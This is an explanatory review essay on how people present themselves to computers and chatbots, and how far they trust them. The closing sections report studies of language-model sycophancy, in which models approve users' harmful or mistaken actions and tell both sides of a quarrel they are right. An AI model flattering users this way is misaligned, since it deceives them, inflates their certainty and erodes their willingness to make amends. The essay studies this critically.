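Researchers detect overly flattering self-descriptions with sets of questions that are also known as lie scales, according to *Impression management in daily life*. They ask about faults that nearly everybody has and virtues that hardly anybody has. The most popular is the Marlowe-Crowne scale. In the version described in *Kill them with kindness*, people mark 33 statements true or false and get a point for each answer that flatters them. A man's claim that he never lies, never gossips or never loses his temper might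 be true, but if he makes thirty such claims, he is probably making his other answers more flattering too.

A later questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has separate scales for impression management and self-deception. The 20-item impression management scale is meant to detect a conscious habit of describing oneself too favourably, while the self-deception scale is meant to detect an unconscious bias in one's own favour.

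These scales have two weaknesses. First, someone who really is as virtuous as he claims will also get a high score. Second, the scales test only for exaggerated virtue, so someone who admits every fault on the list gets the lowest possible score, whether he is being candid or self-deprecating.

A candid answer can make a person look worse without being self-deprecating. Suppose a man drinks 20 glasses of wine a week, and tells a nurse 8 and a computer 19. His answer to the computer is less flattering only because it is closer to the truth. If he had told it that he was a hopeless drunk who would never amount to anything, that would have been self-deprecation. To tell candour from self-deprecation with confidence, researchers would need an independent record, such as a blood test. They often just assume that the more embarrassing answer is truer. This is usually sensible for drink and drugs,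 since few people falsely claim to have a cocaine habit.

### Forms with nobody listening

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. Each compared what people disclosed on a computer form with what they disclosed in an interview or on paper. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, and a positive figure means people disclosed more on the computer.

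| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| All 39 studies | 0.33 |
| The same, without six outlying studies | 0.21 |
| Computer against face-to-face interview | 0.62 |
| Computer against paper form | 0.20 |
| Sensitive questions, such as drug use or mental health | 0.35 |
| Other questions | 0.16 |

The difference was three times as large when the alternative was an interview as when it was a paper form. We would expect this if people hold back mainly because somebody is listening. However, the results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular form.

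The computer's smaller advantage over paper is harder to explain, because there is no human listener with a paper form either. Weisband and Kiesler mention the suggestion that a computer gives people an illusion of privacy, as if their answers "disappear" into it. They also mention that early programs often did not let people go back and change an answer, so some of the extra disclosure may have been accidental.

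The computer's advantage also shrank over time. It averaged 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 and was significantly smaller in those from 1992 to 1994, even among studies that asked sensitive questions. People may have learned that computers store what they type and pass it on, although students, who presumably knew more about computers, showed no smaller an effect than other adults. Or computer forms may have come to look more like ordinary tests, which reminded people that somebody would mark their answers.

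### An interviewer who might be a puppet

Nobody would mistake a form for a person, so these studies can't separate the belief that a person is listening from everything else an interviewer does. In 2014, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer*, did this with a label experiment. Their interviewer was a woman called Ellie, an animated figure on a screen who spoke, nodded and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that." The researchers recruited 239 adults through the advertising website Craigslist. The experiment went as follows:

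1. **Label.** The experimenter told some participants that Ellie used artificial intelligence to hold a conversation. The others heard that Ellie was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room would watch and listen to them and choose what Ellie said. Both groups were told that they would stay anonymous and that nobody would be in the room with them.
2. **Interview.** Ellie began with easy questions, such as where they came from, and went on to symptoms such as poor sleep. Some questions were very personal. Abrams (2014), in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*, gives the example, "What's something you feel guilty about?"
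3. **Questionnaires.** Participants reported how much they had feared the interviewer's bad opinion. They then filled in the Balanced Inventory and rated how easy the system was to use.

Whatever the label, a hidden person really did operate Ellie in some sessions, while a program ran her in the others.

Participants who believed that Ellie was automated reported less fear of disclosing personal things (16.54 against 18.61). The printed effect size is 0.75 standard deviations, but the averages and their standard errors imply only about 0.4. These participants also scored lower on impression management (56.29 against 59.76), a difference of 0.37 standard deviations that was only just significant (*p* = 0.05). The groups did not differ reliably in self-deception, which makes sense if people were adjusting what they told others rather than what they thought of themselves. Whether a person was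 actually operating Ellie made no reliable difference to fear or impression management.

In 2014 the team also published a second paper, with Gale Lucas as lead author, on what people did during the interviews. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, an observer judged how willing participants were to disclose personal information when Ellie asked sensitive questions, such as how close they were to their family. Participants were more open when they thought no human was watching. They also showed more intense sadness on their faces, which the team measured with facial-expression software, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025). This evidence is valuable because it comes from the conversation itself rather than from the questionnaires participants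 filled in afterwards.

The main analysis included only 154 of the 239 participants. The researchers dropped 21 because the hidden operator had found out which label they had been given, and up to nine because the system broke down. Most or all of the remaining 55 or more must have been dropped because they did not say at the end that Ellie was controlled in the way they were told. Excluding people based on what they believed can undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, people who believed that such a fluent interviewer was a program may have been more at ease with machines to begin with.

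The "puppet" label also led participants to believe that a stranger was in the next room, not just that a person was controlling Ellie. One participant complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there," referring to the people listening in. The experiment therefore tested the effect of being watched at least as much as the effect of talking to a person rather than a machine.

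The participants who believed there was a human operator claimed more virtue and hid more of their sadness. The students in the 2007 mock job interview also presented themselves more favourably to a supposed human, by smiling more. These results go against the idea that people belittle themselves before anyone they take for a person.

### Soldiers and their symptoms

Candour matters most when an honest answer can hurt the person giving it. American soldiers returning from a deployment fill in an official health form that goes into their military record, and many fear that admitting to symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) will harm their careers. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) compared the official form, an anonymous version of it and a virtual interviewer. Each covered the same three symptoms: unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders,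 and being constantly on guard.

In the first study, 24 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer. In a second study, with 126 soldiers and veterans, the difference between the interviewer and the anonymous form was smaller (1.21 against 1.05) and not quite significant (*p* = 0.08).

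Lucas and colleagues conclude that a sympathetic interviewer draws people out in a way that anonymity alone does not. They may be right, but the interviewer asked people to tell stories ("Can you tell me about any bad dreams...?"), which can bring out symptoms they would not have ticked on a form. Everyone had also filled in the anonymous form first, so they had already had time to think about the questions.

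In the second study, only people who had scored below the median on a longer PTSD questionnaire reported more symptoms to the interviewer. Soldiers who hide their symptoms on paper may have been more open with the interviewer. But some people will have scored low by chance or because they don't like ticking boxes, and we would expect them to report more in conversation even if they weren't hiding anything.

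A soldier who admits to nightmares is reporting a symptom, perhaps because he wants treatment. He isn't belittling himself, and he isn't deferring to the interviewer, who has expressed no opinion for him to accept.

### Whether a face brings the reserve back

The Computers Are Social Actors theory predicts that if people hold back when they believe a person is listening, they will also hold back with anything that looks or sounds like a person. In an early experiment by Lee Sproull and colleagues, people answered a computer "counsellor" that appeared either as text or as a talking face. Weisband and Kiesler report that people revealed less to the face than to the text.

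Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, in *Social Presence in Web Surveys* (2001), tested the idea on a far larger scale, with 3,047 web survey respondents. Some versions showed a photograph of one of the researchers, a man or a woman, with a greeting such as "Hi! My name is Roger Tourangeau." Others showed only the study's logo. For half of the respondents, the program also called itself "I", used their names and repeated some of their earlier answers.

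The survey measured social desirability with 16 items from the Marlowe-Crowne scale and the 20 impression management items that Gratch's team later used. As another measure, it counted up to seven embarrassing admissions, such as having used cocaine, drinking almost every day or not having voted.

| | Logo | Man's picture | Woman's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social desirability (0–16) | 7.95 | 7.77 | 7.85 |
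| Impression management (0–20) | 8.87 | 8.73 | 8.84 |
| Embarrassing admissions (0–7) | 3.27 | 3.21 | 3.31 |

None of these differences was significant, and the chattier program made no significant difference either. About a thousand people saw each picture, which gave the survey a good chance of detecting a difference as small as an eighth of a standard deviation. An experiment with 202 members of a web panel gave very similar results.

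The pictures did affect one set of answers in the way Tourangeau and colleagues had predicted. On a scale from 8 to 24 measuring attitudes to the roles of men and women, people gave slightly more feminist answers when they saw the woman (18.19) than when they saw the man (17.77). This could be a kind of deference, as when people avoid saying something that might offend the person in front of them, but Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that the photograph may just have brought women to mind.

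The survey is strong evidence that adding a face and a first name to a form doesn't make people more guarded. It is weaker evidence about an animated interviewer like Ellie, because a photograph doesn't talk or appear to listen. The respondents also knew in every version that researchers would receive their answers, so the picture didn't change who would see them.

Results with more lifelike interviewers are mixed:

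- **Animated faces.** *Beyond Likeability* describes an experiment by Lind and colleagues on topics such as drug use and sexual behaviour. People disclosed more to an automated interviewer than to a human one if it had only a voice. When it had a face, there was little or no difference.
- **A character that confesses.** Kang and Morie (2013) put questions about lying and other misbehaviour to 294 people, through either a text form or a human-like character. In some versions the interviewer confessed first, with lines such as "I tell lies too if I have to." Neither the character nor the confessions made a significant overall difference to how virtuous people claimed to be.
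- **Recorded video.** *Video in Survey Interviews* found that people disclosed more on several questions when a recorded human interviewer asked them than when they read the questions on a web page.

Giving a machine interviewer a face can make people more reserved, less reserved or neither. The face may remind people that they could be judged, but it may also make them answer more carefully. A lifelike interviewer doesn't reliably make people as reserved as they are when they think a human is there.

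### A chatbot called Sam

A more recent experiment suggests that a human label can affect people who don't believe it. Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*. According to *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025), 22 adults each talked with two chatbots that followed the same script and asked about health, work, social life and personal goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant.

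Participants wrote longer answers to Sam and felt they had disclosed more. They also found Sam more comforting and thought Sam was more able to feel and act. Yet most suspected that both partners were chatbots, and Laban told Dolan that "almost everyone knew".

If people treated a partner differently only when they believed it was human, this group should have treated Sam and D12 alike. The result therefore counts against Gratch and colleagues' explanation of their own findings, which attributes them entirely to the belief that a human is listening. It fits the view that people respond to social cues out of habit, whatever they think is behind them.

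But the experiment is too small to settle the matter. Every participant also met both partners, so they could easily see that the label was the main difference and guess what the researchers hoped to find. The names "Sam" and "Chatbot D12" differ in warmth too, and some people may have written less to D12 because the name put them off. People who suspected that Sam was a chatbot may still have written a little more to him in case he was human.

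The finding about length is plausible, since the much larger experiment by Kleinert and colleagues also found that people wrote more to a partner labelled human. It is still uncertain whether the label affects people who are sure it is false. A cleaner test would tell everyone they were talking to a chatbot, and call it Sam for half of them and D12 for the rest. If the first half still wrote more, the reason could not be that they believed they were talking to a person.

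People opened up more to Ellie when they thought she was a machine, but more to Sam, who was supposed to be human. The results can be reconciled by looking at the topics. Sam's experiment counted words on fairly neutral topics, and people write more when they think somebody is interested. Ellie asked about guilt and regret, which people may be less willing to discuss if they think a stranger is listening. A woman might chat at length to a person about her job and her running, but prefer to talk to a machine about her drinking.

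### When the machine decides

Ellie could not give people anything or refuse them anything, but companies increasingly use AI to decide which applicants to hire, and applicants who know this have good reason to impress it. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in 12 studies with 13,342 participants that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI will assess them.

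The table shows results from three of the studies. In each, people rated themselves on scales from 1 to 7 after learning that either an AI or a human would assess them.

| Setting and trait | Participants | Assessed by AI | Assessed by a human | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real job advertisement, analytical | 278 | 4.41 | 4.02 | 0.25 |
| Imagined college application, analytical | 513 | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
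| Imagined college application, intuitive | Same 513 | 4.20 | 4.82 | −0.43 |
| Two-stage study, first stage, analytical | 1,138, including an unassessed group | 5.85 | 5.60 | 0.26 |

These effects are small to medium. The job advertisement for an event planner is the most realistic test, but the researchers could not assign freelancers to its two versions strictly at random.

People can rate themselves highly on every trait, so four further studies made them rank traits instead. Goergen and colleagues told participants that their answers would decide whether they joined a paid research pool. Participants then ranked eight flattering descriptions of themselves, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least accurate. The ranks of the four analytical descriptions were added up, so a lower total meant a more analytical self-description. Totals could run from 10 (all four at the top)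 to 26 (all four at the bottom), with 18 for an even mixture. In the first study, with 1,789 people, the median was 16 with an algorithm as the assessor and 18 with a person. The effect is small (*r* = 0.11), but it appeared in all four studies.

The shift seems to come from people's beliefs about how machines assess them. In the college study, participants were much more likely to think that the AI would put analytical qualities first than that a human would (5.79 against 4.19). To test whether this belief was the cause, Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. These participants ranked themselves as no more analytical than people assessed by a human did. Another group, asked to explain why an algorithm might also take emotion and intuition into account, presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people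 assessed by a human did.

This is better evidence than a correlation. However, more people dropped out when they had a writing task, so those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious. The belief itself may be wrong, since an AI can reward whatever its makers train it to.

In the two-stage study, Goergen and colleagues also asked some people to describe themselves without any assessment. They averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people assessed by a human and 5.85 for people assessed by AI. So people played themselves up for both assessors, but more than twice as much for AI. Participants who faced both kinds of assessor, at least four days apart, also changed their descriptions to suit each one, so they can't have been reporting a settled view of themselves both times.

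Such changes could affect who gets the job. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer accepted only applicants who rated themselves above 6, then 27% of participants would be selected when assessed by an AI but not when assessed by a human. Some of them would have moved above the cutoff even with the same assessor, because people rarely answer a questionnaire identically twice. Other participants would be selected only when assessed by a human. If they made up 10%, for example, the share selected would be 17 percentage points higher under an AI, rather than 27. Employers also seldom hire on the basis of a single self-rating.

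These applicants managed impressions more for a machine than for a person, while Ellie's participants did the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the applicants wanted a place, whereas Ellie's participants wanted nothing from her. Leary and Kowalski's account predicts this difference, because people care more about how they come across to anyone who controls something they want. This can happen even when the audience is a machine, since an applicant who sees the program as just a way of sorting candidates can still give the answers she thinks will get her selected.

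In Jones and Pittman's terms, the applicants were promoting themselves, claiming the kind of competence they thought the machine would reward. They presumably saw no point in ingratiation, since hardly anyone expects hiring software to like them, and supplication would be just as useless with software that feels no pity. People who think of a machine as cold and logical therefore have less reason to play themselves down in front of it than in front of a human boss.

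Some of the applicants' answers look modest. They described themselves as less intuitive under AI assessment, and in exploratory results from the two-stage study they also claimed less creativity, less willingness to take risks, less concern for ethical and social matters, and less effort. Most of this is probably part of the same strategy, since someone who wants to seem analytical may be happy to look less creative. The lower claims about effort are harder to explain, because any employer would want a hard worker. Perhaps people think a machine will assess only results.

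Telling applicants that a human will make the final decision reduces the shift but doesn't eliminate it. In a study with 2,330 participants, the median total in the ranking task was 18 when AI alone did the assessment, 19 when an AI did the first rounds and a person made the final decision, and 20 when a person alone did the assessment.

An employer could also make it harder for applicants to guess which answers will look good. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (2025) used a chatbot trained to infer applicants' personality traits, instead of a questionnaire that asks about them. It found less social desirability bias with the chatbot than with standard tests, but the chatbot's results were also worse at predicting what they were meant to predict (lower predictive validity).

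## Whether people trust a chatbot more when it seems to have a mind or flatters them

Job applicants change how they describe themselves because of what they believe about the machine assessing them, and such beliefs could also affect how far people accept a machine's answers. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) argue in *All Too Human?* that when a chatbot has human-like features, users tend to trust it and grow attached to it, and may then rely on it too much or become easier to manipulate. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* raises a similar worry about users who wrongly credit language models with mental states.

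Research on older machines gives the worry some support. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) cites experiments in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, none of which affected how well it drove. In another experiment, people lost trust in an agent that made mistakes more slowly when it was human-like.

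*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. A study that measures only attitudes therefore cannot show that anyone over-trusts a chatbot in practice.

### Thinking and feeling

People can credit something with one part of a mind and not another. Most people, for example, think a baby feels a great deal but plans very little. When psychologists asked people to rate the mental capacities of babies, animals, robots and others, the ratings fell into two groups. One group, intelligence, includes memory, reasoning and planning. The other, experience, includes feelings such as pleasure and fear.

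In Stone (2025), *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, 529 people rated ChatGPT's capacity to think above that of infants, animals and robots, but not above that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience below that of everything else except robots.

Believing that a chatbot is intelligent and believing that it has feelings lead to different predictions about trust. Someone who thinks a chatbot is intelligent has a reason to believe what it tells her about the population of Colombia. Thinking that it has feelings gives her no such reason, but it could make her reluctant to contradict the chatbot, as she might be with a person whose feelings she could hurt. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the first is informational influence and the second is normative influence. So if people over-trust machines because they take them for persons, those who think a chatbot has feelings should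 accept more of its answers than others who think it equally intelligent.

Surveys can exaggerate how firmly people believe that a chatbot is conscious. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. Afterwards, three-quarters rated it as conscious to some degree. But when the researchers asked them to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More of them mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

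How other people talk about chatbots may also affect these beliefs, but the evidence is mixed. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Kim, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) showed 470 people either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models. Stone varied whether news stories described the models in human or computational terms, and found no effect.

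### Advice about populations

Colombatto and colleagues tested the two predictions in July and August 2024 with 410 American adults, chosen to match the population in age and gender. Each participant did two tasks, in random order.

In the advice task, participants answered 40 questions such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their minds. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy. In the rating task, participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of conscious experience on a scale from 1 to 100, then did the same for ten capacities related to intelligence and ten related to experience.

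The researchers measured advice-taking as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to ChatGPT's answer. ChatGPT's advice differed from the participant's answer on 38.6% of questions, about 15 of the 40, and participants switched in 58.3% of these cases, about nine times each.

Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, by about 3 percentage points for each 10-point difference in rating in the fitted model. This relationship is clear but modest, because some people switched almost every time and others almost never. Participants who credited ChatGPT with more experience, or feeling, took slightly less of its advice, though this relationship was weak.

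Consciousness ratings were also very slightly negatively correlated with advice-taking (*r* = −0.10). This result is fragile because Colombatto and colleagues recruited more people after an inconclusive first look at the data, which makes an ordinary significance test less reliable. However, they also compared the hypotheses directly and found strong evidence against a positive correlation.

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (*r* = 0.25), but in the advice task they were no more willing than others to act on what it told them. The researchers would have missed this difference between stated trust and behavior if they had used only a questionnaire.

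### What the correlations leave open

The researchers did not change what anyone believed about ChatGPT, so they cannot show that thinking it intelligent made people take its advice. Enthusiasm for technology could lead someone both to rate ChatGPT highly and to follow it, and so could a low opinion of oneself. A participant who thinks she is hopeless at geography may be both more willing to accept advice and more impressed by anything that seems to know the answers. The researchers did not ask participants how good they thought they were, so they cannot tell whether self-deprecation played any part.

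Participants who did the advice task before rating ChatGPT's intelligence gave it about the same ratings as those who did the task afterwards, so it is less likely that people judged it intelligent because they had just followed its advice.

We can't conclude much from these results about people who are convinced that a chatbot has feelings, because the study included few of them. The average rating was 59 for intelligence but only 12 for experience, and 43% of participants gave consciousness the lowest possible score. The task also had no emotional content, and a user who believes that a chatbot cares about her might follow its advice about her marriage even if she ignores its views on Colombia.

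The study also cannot show whether a switching rate of 58.3% was too high. Participants were right 62.7% of the time on their own, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. Each question had only two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the advice disagreed, one of them was right. On average, the advice was right in about half of these cases, so participants who switched at random would have got about the same score however often they switched. Accuracy after the advice was 63.1%, practically unchanged. Switching was somewhat reasonable, since participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT, and a language model might be expected to know which countries are larger.

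### One word and a voice

To find out whether seeming human causes trust, researchers have to change how human the chatbot seems while keeping its answers the same. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt. Its 2,165 American participants clicked through 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and all received the same prepared answers. Half only read the answers, and half also heard them in a synthetic female voice. The answers began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

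The voice made the system seem more human, but by less than a point on a scale that ran up to 25. Participants who heard it also rated the answers as more accurate. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were no less likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere.

The word "I" did not make the system seem more human. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate, but had no overall effect. One word may have been too small a change. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 kinds of wording that can make a chatbot seem human, including claims to be vulnerable or to have an identity.

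In the same data, participants who found the system more human also rated it as much more trustworthy, although changing the voice or the pronoun had no effect on its overall trustworthiness. Part of this misleading correlation comes from the questionnaire, because competence was one of the five items in the human-likeness score. Anyone who thought the system was good at its job would therefore give it a higher human-likeness score and would naturally trust it more too.

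The Google study *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* varied the same two cues. It found that people aged 18 to 26 saw the system as less human, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate than older people did. This resembles the later politeness experiments, in which young adults were the ones who did not soften their ratings of a computer.

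### Warmer chatbots

In a much stronger test, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues let 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States hold a real conversation with GPT-4o. Participants knew that they were talking to a language model, and mostly discussed everyday topics such as food. The researchers varied two things:

- **Design.** The human-like version had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The other version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral tone.
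- **Sociability.** The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept to facts and the task.

Participants then played a trust game, in which a player decides how many points to give a partner, who may or may not give some back. The points were worth something to them, so the game measured more than the trust they reported.

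People rated the version that was both human-like and sociable 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale, and they wrote more to it. But they entrusted it with almost the same number of points as the plainest version (*d* = 0.002). The groups, of about 600 people each, were large enough to rule out even a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

The human-like design did not make the chatbot seem more intelligent, competent or conscious. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that this is why trust did not change, and their explanation fits the link between intelligence ratings and advice-taking. However, handing over points depends on whether a player expects the partner to be generous, which is different from believing its answers. If anything, warmth should matter more in such a game than in a geography quiz, so its lack of effect is surprising.

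The average may hide differences between countries. Brazilians said they trusted AI more after talking to a human-like version, while Japanese participants said they trusted it less after talking to a version that had the human-like design but wasn't sociable. These comparisons rest on about 100 people per version in each country, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of two qualities. These were warmth and competence for 58 of the 115 participants, and two kinds of empathy (recognising what someone feels and sharing the feeling) for the other 57. Each participant encountered all nine combinations of levels and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

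| Change from minimal to maximal | Effect on seeming human | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Not significant | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Recognising feelings | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Sharing feelings | +0.49 | Not significant |

The qualities that made the chatbot seem human were therefore largely different from those that made people trust it. Unlike in the trust game, warmth raised trust somewhat, but trust was measured only by ratings, and the participants were mostly students who met warm and cold versions one after another and could easily compare them. Most of the effect of competence came between the minimal and medium levels. Trusting a visibly incompetent chatbot less is good judgement, so the largest number in the table is not evidence of over-trust.

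### How often chatbots take the user's side

A chatbot can also gain trust through what it tells users about themselves. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 language models and then tested its effects on people. The study appeared in *Science* in March 2026, after a shorter preprint (Cheng and colleagues, 2025).

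Earlier research had mostly tested whether models agreed with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng and colleagues tested whether models approved of what users had done. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. One writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. According to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

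For the advice requests and the harmful statements, another language model sorted the replies. The researchers then calculated an endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = replies that approve ÷ (replies that approve + replies that disapprove)

For example, if a model approves of 60 actions, disapproves of 20 and avoids the question 120 times, its rate is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. Leaving out the evasive replies makes the measure more reliable, but the rate for advice requests is then typically based on fewer than a third of those requests.

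On those requests, human advisers approved 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, which would put it at about 87%. The models also approved of 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions and sided with the writer in 51% of the quarrels.

The figure for the quarrels could reflect poor judgement as well as flattery. The models could answer only that the writer was or was not in the wrong, so a model that chose at random would have sided with the writer half the time. The human rate was zero only because the researchers had selected the posts that way. To tell flattery from poor judgement, one has to check whether a model's verdict changes with the person asking.

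In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) did this with 1,000 quarrels, each told from both sides. In one version of one quarrel, a 15-year-old is angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A model counts as morally sycophantic if it tells both of them that they were not at fault. This test is better but still imperfect, because in some quarrels neither person has done anything wrong.

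Klem and Peters mainly wanted to know whether the way people reach a model affects how sycophantic it is. Most users type into a chat product, such as the ChatGPT website. Researchers usually use a programming interface, which sends prompts to the model without the instructions and other features that companies add to chat products. Klem and Peters put the same prompts to four models both ways and collected 57,000 replies. Besides moral sycophancy, they counted replies that validated the user, softened criticism or accepted the user's description of events without question. The table gives the share of sycophantic results across all four measures.

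| Model | Chat product | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the chat product than through the programming interface. DeepSeek was the exception, mainly because it told both sides they were in the right in 82.3% of quarrels through the programming interface but in only 43.0% in the chat product. Studies that use programming interfaces may therefore understate how much flattery most people receive, though not for every model. Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their chat products to be warm and supportive, but could not see those instructions.

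Some of what they counted may be ordinary tact. Their measures treat sycophancy as protecting the user's "face", in Goffman's sense. Maya also softened her criticism when she told the head of department about the wrong total, but her correction was still accurate. Telling both sides of a quarrel that they are in the right is more troubling, because a user learns nothing from a verdict she would have received whatever she had done.

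### What flattery does to the person flattered

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

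The table shows how the answers of people who received approval differed from those of people who received criticism, on scales of about seven points.

| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, label varied | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
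| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received approval were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They thought the adviser was more capable and honest, although it had taken their side in quarrels where most outsiders would not have. The effects were smaller for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had settled opinions about those. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

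The experiments had no neutral adviser, so we cannot tell how much of each difference came from approval and how much from criticism. An adviser that calls a user's conduct unjustified for eight rounds may lose trust that an even-handed one would have kept. The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. They could have learned more by also asking participants before the conversation how right they thought they were, and comparing that with their answer afterwards.

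Two of the experiments also varied how human the adviser seemed. In one, half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine. The friendly tone did not significantly change how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. In the other, some participants believed that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed it was a person trusted the adviser more, by 0.56 points for ability and 1.09 for integrity, but the reply did not influence their view of the quarrel any more or less. This agrees with what Boissin and colleagues found when they labelled a language model as a human expert.

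So people can trust a machine less than a person and still be influenced by it just as much. In the population quiz, people who believed that ChatGPT was conscious said they trusted it more but did not take more of its advice. In both cases, the trust people reported was a poor guide to how much the machine influenced them.

### Why flattery is a different route from deference

A user can trust a flattering chatbot without putting its judgement ahead of her own, because it agrees with her. She may end up fully believing its verdict and thinking more highly of herself. Some users do rank a chatbot above themselves, but flattery can also win the trust of people who would never do so.

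It can even work on people who reason carefully, if they misjudge how readily the chatbot approves. Suppose Priya missed her brother's wedding for a work trip and thinks it equally likely that she was right or wrong to do so. She asks a candid friend, who tells 90% of people who are in the right that they were right, but also 10% of people who are in the wrong. If the friend says that Priya was right, the chance that she really was rises from 50% to 90%:

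0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

Now suppose she asks a chatbot that also approves of 90% of people who are in the right, but approves of 50% of those who are in the wrong, which is close to the average for the Reddit quarrels. Its approval should raise the chance only to 64%:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

If Priya assumes that the chatbot is as candid as her friend, she will be 90% sure when she should be 64% sure. She would be trusting it too much because she is mistaken about its standards, and she could make this mistake without thinking that it has feelings or is wiser than she is.

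Participants seem to have made this kind of mistake. Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint that people called the flattering model "objective", "fair" and free from bias about as often as they said this of the critical one. In the experiment that varied the label, flattery also had more effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. People who see machines as objective may be especially easy to flatter, because they assume that a program has no reason to be nice to them.

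This resembles the ingratiation that Jones studied, but with the roles reversed. A language model's flattery can also work without any wish to win favour. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, and participants in these experiments rated the approving replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. This training can therefore reward flattery even if nobody at the company intends it.

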